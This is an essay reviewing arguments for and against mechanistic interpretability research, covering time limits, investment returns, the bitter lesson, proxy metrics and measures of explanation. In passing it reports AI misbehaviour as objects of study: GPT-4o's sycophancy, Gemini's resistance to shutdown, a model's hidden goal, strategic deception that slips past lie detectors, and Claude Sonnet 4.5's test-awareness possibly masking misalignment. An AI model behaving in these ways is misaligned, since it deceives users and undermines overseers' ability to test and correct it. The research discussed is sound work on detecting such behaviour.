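Nanda's team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries and that strict time limits might prevent some of them. But the team argues that researchers already do too much undirected research because they enjoy it, so the next person choosing a project should be more pragmatic.

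Whether a time limit helps depends on whether good ideas look promising early. Suppose a share $p$ of research directions would succeed after 26 weeks of work. In the first two weeks, a good direction looks promising with probability $q$ and a bad one with probability $f$. A researcher who continues only with promising directions has an expected number of successes per week of

$$\frac{pq}{2 + 24\,\bigl(pq + (1-p)f\bigr)},$$

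while one who always works for the full 26 weeks has $p/26$. With $p = 10\%$, $q = 50\%$ and $f = 10\%$, the time limit raises the yearly total from 0.20 to 0.49. If good directions look no more promising than bad ones, so that $q$ is also 10%, the total falls to 0.12. Ngo's objection amounts to the claim that the deepest ideas have a low $q$. Newton and Darwin can't settle that, because history remembers few of the people who spent decades on ideas that failed.

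Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, uses Galileo as his example. Galileo built a telescope with glass from Murano, where glassmakers made lenses for spectacles. The Venetian Senate valued the telescope for spotting ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, because Galileo hoped to shed light on the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the post. The corrected story is a good example of theory guiding a search, because Copernicus's theory had given Galileo a reason to study the sky.

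### Investment and returns

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the field has had long enough to prove itself. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that companies and institutes have spent more than a decade and millions of dollars on it, with returns that are "roughly nonexistent". They give a list of techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed:

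- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, but some barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different dataset.
- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

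Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to grasp. If that were possible, they argue, the model could have been far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Interpretability has had some successes alongside its real failures, so "roughly nonexistent" goes too far. StreamingLLM came out of a study of attention, and relevance patching improved predictions of planted rules. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a rival to the transformer. He counts informal analysis of models as interpretability, which makes his list longer than sceptics would accept. He also concedes that he has no success story for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people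 noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which Anthropic published the month after his essay, supports his case better.

The compression argument applies to complete explanations of a model, so it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, such as Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and steers patterns of activity across many neurons. Difference-in-means, a simple tool of this kind, did worse than both prompts and fitted directions on AxBench, so a strict test of returns would count against their proposal too.

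### When the metric replaces the question

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh worries about nearly the opposite, that demanding returns will drive out understanding. He describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for whether they improve a chosen metric. Research on a model's internals takes extra work but has to compete with methods that skip that work. Over time, only the projects that win on the metric survive, whether or not researchers learned anything from them. Yogesh expects natural-language autoencoders to fail on both scoreboards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may include thoughts that weren't there. The later CHIVE results support him on prediction.

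Google DeepMind's team accepts part of this, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep asking how the proxy might diverge from the real goal, but this works only if the researchers notice when it does.

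Their better reply is that a proxy task can test understanding itself, as in the exercise where teams tried to uncover a model's hidden goal. Orgad and colleagues propose a broader test of whether an insight leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Shortcuts can work on either test. For instance, semantic search of the training data did well in the hidden-goal exercise, but Nanda's team thinks it unclear whether that would work on a real case.

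### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known argument for search over theory. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods using a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton recalls that this dismayed the many researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs.

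Much of the evidence on steering and probing fits the bitter lesson. Directions fitted to examples by gradient descent beat directions from theory, and ordinary classifiers beat probes built from supposedly meaningful concepts. But the gradient estimate for circuits and relevance patching are also general methods that contain no human ideas about which concepts a model should have. Potts makes this point about positional encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token is. Researchers studied how models used them, found their limits and designed better ones, which helped make very long inputs possible. The company Goodfire likewise argues in *Intentional Design* that guiding training by understanding what a model is learning doesn't mean hard-wiring human preconceptions. The bitter lesson counts mainly against theories that prescribe a network's concepts, and less against theories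 about how a change spreads through the network's arithmetic.

When the goal is an explanation, Sutton's second point matters more. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers not to build simple accounts of them into AI systems. His advice is about designing systems and doesn't rule out studying finished ones. But if he is right about the complexity, any simple explanation of a network will leave a lot out.

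Researchers could also apply the lesson by searching for explanations. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, proposes training AI assistants to answer questions about another model's internals, and considers this the approach "most aligned with the bitter lesson". *Predictive Concept Decoders* describes such a system. One network compresses activations into a short list of concepts, a second uses that list to answer questions about the model's behaviour, and training rewards accurate predictions.

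A search of this kind needs a score, and prediction is easier to score than explanation. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on CHIVE's experiments became much better at predicting behaviour but often explained it wrongly. Similarly, *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts that automated interpretability research will work mainly on problems with well-specified objectives. Steinhardt wants the assistant to understand the model completely. Even if it does, a person who relies on the assistant may have accurate answers but no explanation that she can check. Human theories of explanation are therefore still necessary despite the bitter lesson, because someone has to decide what a good explanation is before a program can search for one.

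### "The tool works, so the theory is right"

A tool's success supports the theory behind it only if the tool would probably have failed had the theory been false. In Bayesian terms, if $T$ is the theory and $W$ is the tool's success,

$$\frac{P(T \mid W)}{P(\text{not } T \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid T)}{P(W \mid \text{not } T)} \cdot \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)}.$$

A successful fact edit can give only weak support to the theory that chose where to edit. ROME scored 99% at the layer chosen by causal tracing, but Hase and colleagues found that it scored above 96% at almost every other layer. If we treat these scores as rough probabilities of success with and without the right location, their ratio is 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03. Someone who gave the location theory a 50% chance before seeing a successful edit would then raise it to about 51%.

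Researchers can get stronger evidence by removing the information that should matter under the theory. GraSP's pruned networks did equally well after researchers reversed its ranking, and SAEs with partly random weights did almost as well in probing as trained ones. Both tools worked mostly for reasons other than the proposed one.

A risky prediction can also support a claim of understanding. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" would confuse GPT-2 small. There would have been little reason to expect this if the model didn't track repeated names, so the result supports the mechanism they proposed much more than a successful ROME edit supports causal tracing.

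### "Search won, so the theory is wrong"

A true theory can lose to search if it describes something other than what the task rewards. Suppose a theory correctly gives the value of some quantity $R(c)$ for every option $c$, such as how much information about a fact each layer contains. The task rewards a different quantity, $U(c)$, such as how well an edit works at that layer. If $c_R$ is the option with the highest $R$, then

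$$U(c_R) \le \max_c U(c),$$

and the gap can be large even though the theory is right about every layer.

SynthSAEBench is a clear case, because SAE latents lost to logistic regression there even though superposition was true by design.

Researchers could use this defence to excuse any theory, so it needs a limit. A practical prediction usually combines a theory with a bridging assumption about why the theory should help with the task. For SAE probes, the theory was that SAEs recover the model's concepts, and the bridging assumption was that a probe built on a few real concepts generalises better. A loss shows that at least one of these is false, and researchers can test them separately to find out which. The "living room" latent's failure in French is more damaging to the theory than a low average score, because it is direct evidence that the latent didn't represent the concept. Researchers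 should also state the bridging assumption before the comparison, or they can blame it for every loss.

### Prediction, control and explanation

People often use "understanding" to mean several abilities at once. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger divides what interpretability might offer into predicting, controlling and understanding models. Understanding needs its own definition, and philosophers of science have one in the idea of mechanistic explanation.

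Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply this idea to neural networks, arguing that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's working parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the system's behaviour. To find one, researchers look for patterns, divide the behaviour into functions, locate those functions in the system and test the result by experiment. The indirect-object circuit is an explanation of this kind because it assigns roles to groups of heads and traces how the signal passes between them. A list of important edges does neither, so it isn't a mechanistic explanation, however well it reproduces the model's answers.

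Kästner and Crook expect such explanations to improve prediction and control as well. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. The example has no control group, though, and someone who tried odd images without examining any neurons might have found the same weakness.

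Since one ability doesn't guarantee the others, each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Result that supports it | Result that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| "We can predict the model" | Better forecasts for new inputs than someone with only the transcript can make | A plausible account of past answers |
| "We can control the model" | An intervention that works on new cases and does no more damage than simpler methods | A probe that detects the behaviour |
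| "We can explain the model" | Experiments on separate parts that have the effects their supposed roles imply | A small circuit that gives the same answers as the model |

The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained could make predictions without providing an explanation. Gradient descent finds steering vectors that control a model, but it doesn't show what those vectors do. A correct explanation can also give little control, as the weak link between tracing and editing suggests.

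Leo Gao of OpenAI gives two reasons for wanting explanations even when prediction and control are easier to get. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares studying a model's internals to using a debugger, which can reveal false assumptions a programmer didn't know she was making. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future models. Results from pruning modestly support the second reason, because Wanda's derived score carried over to other model families better than some of OptiShear's searched formulas.

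Gao wants to understand networks fully, and he thinks progress is measurable. The indirect-object circuit described in 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it trained to be easy to interpret. He admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of. One commenter replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and argued that even a reliable answer to a single question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network.

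Partial explanations therefore need a measure of how much they cover. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from 2023, discusses one based on prediction error. Researchers replace a component's output first with its average, giving error $L_0$, and then with the output their explanation implies, giving error $L_E$. If the intact model has error $L_M$, the share explained is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_E}{L_0 - L_M}.$$

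One head in GPT-2 small lowers the probability of repeating earlier words. An account of this role explained 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version explained 30–40%. A sceptic in one dialogue warned that even high percentages can mislead when the measure is applied to a whole model. GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a crude baseline, so an explanation of 90% of GPT-4's performance might cover only abilities that much weaker models share. By the sceptic's rough estimate, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform no better than GPT-3.5. The sceptic's opponent replied that the important differences between the models may lie in a few places, which an explanation could cover without reaching 98% everywhere.

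A safety claim can depend on an effect that nobody has explained. When steering raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment, Anthropic's auditors interpreted the rise as behaviour that the model's awareness of tests had been hiding. Google DeepMind's team points out that the steering vector might instead have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour itself, though the team doubts that this happened. Comparisons with random vectors of the same strength couldn't rule it out, because random vectors wouldn't contain those concepts. The auditors would have to find out what the steering vector changes inside the model.
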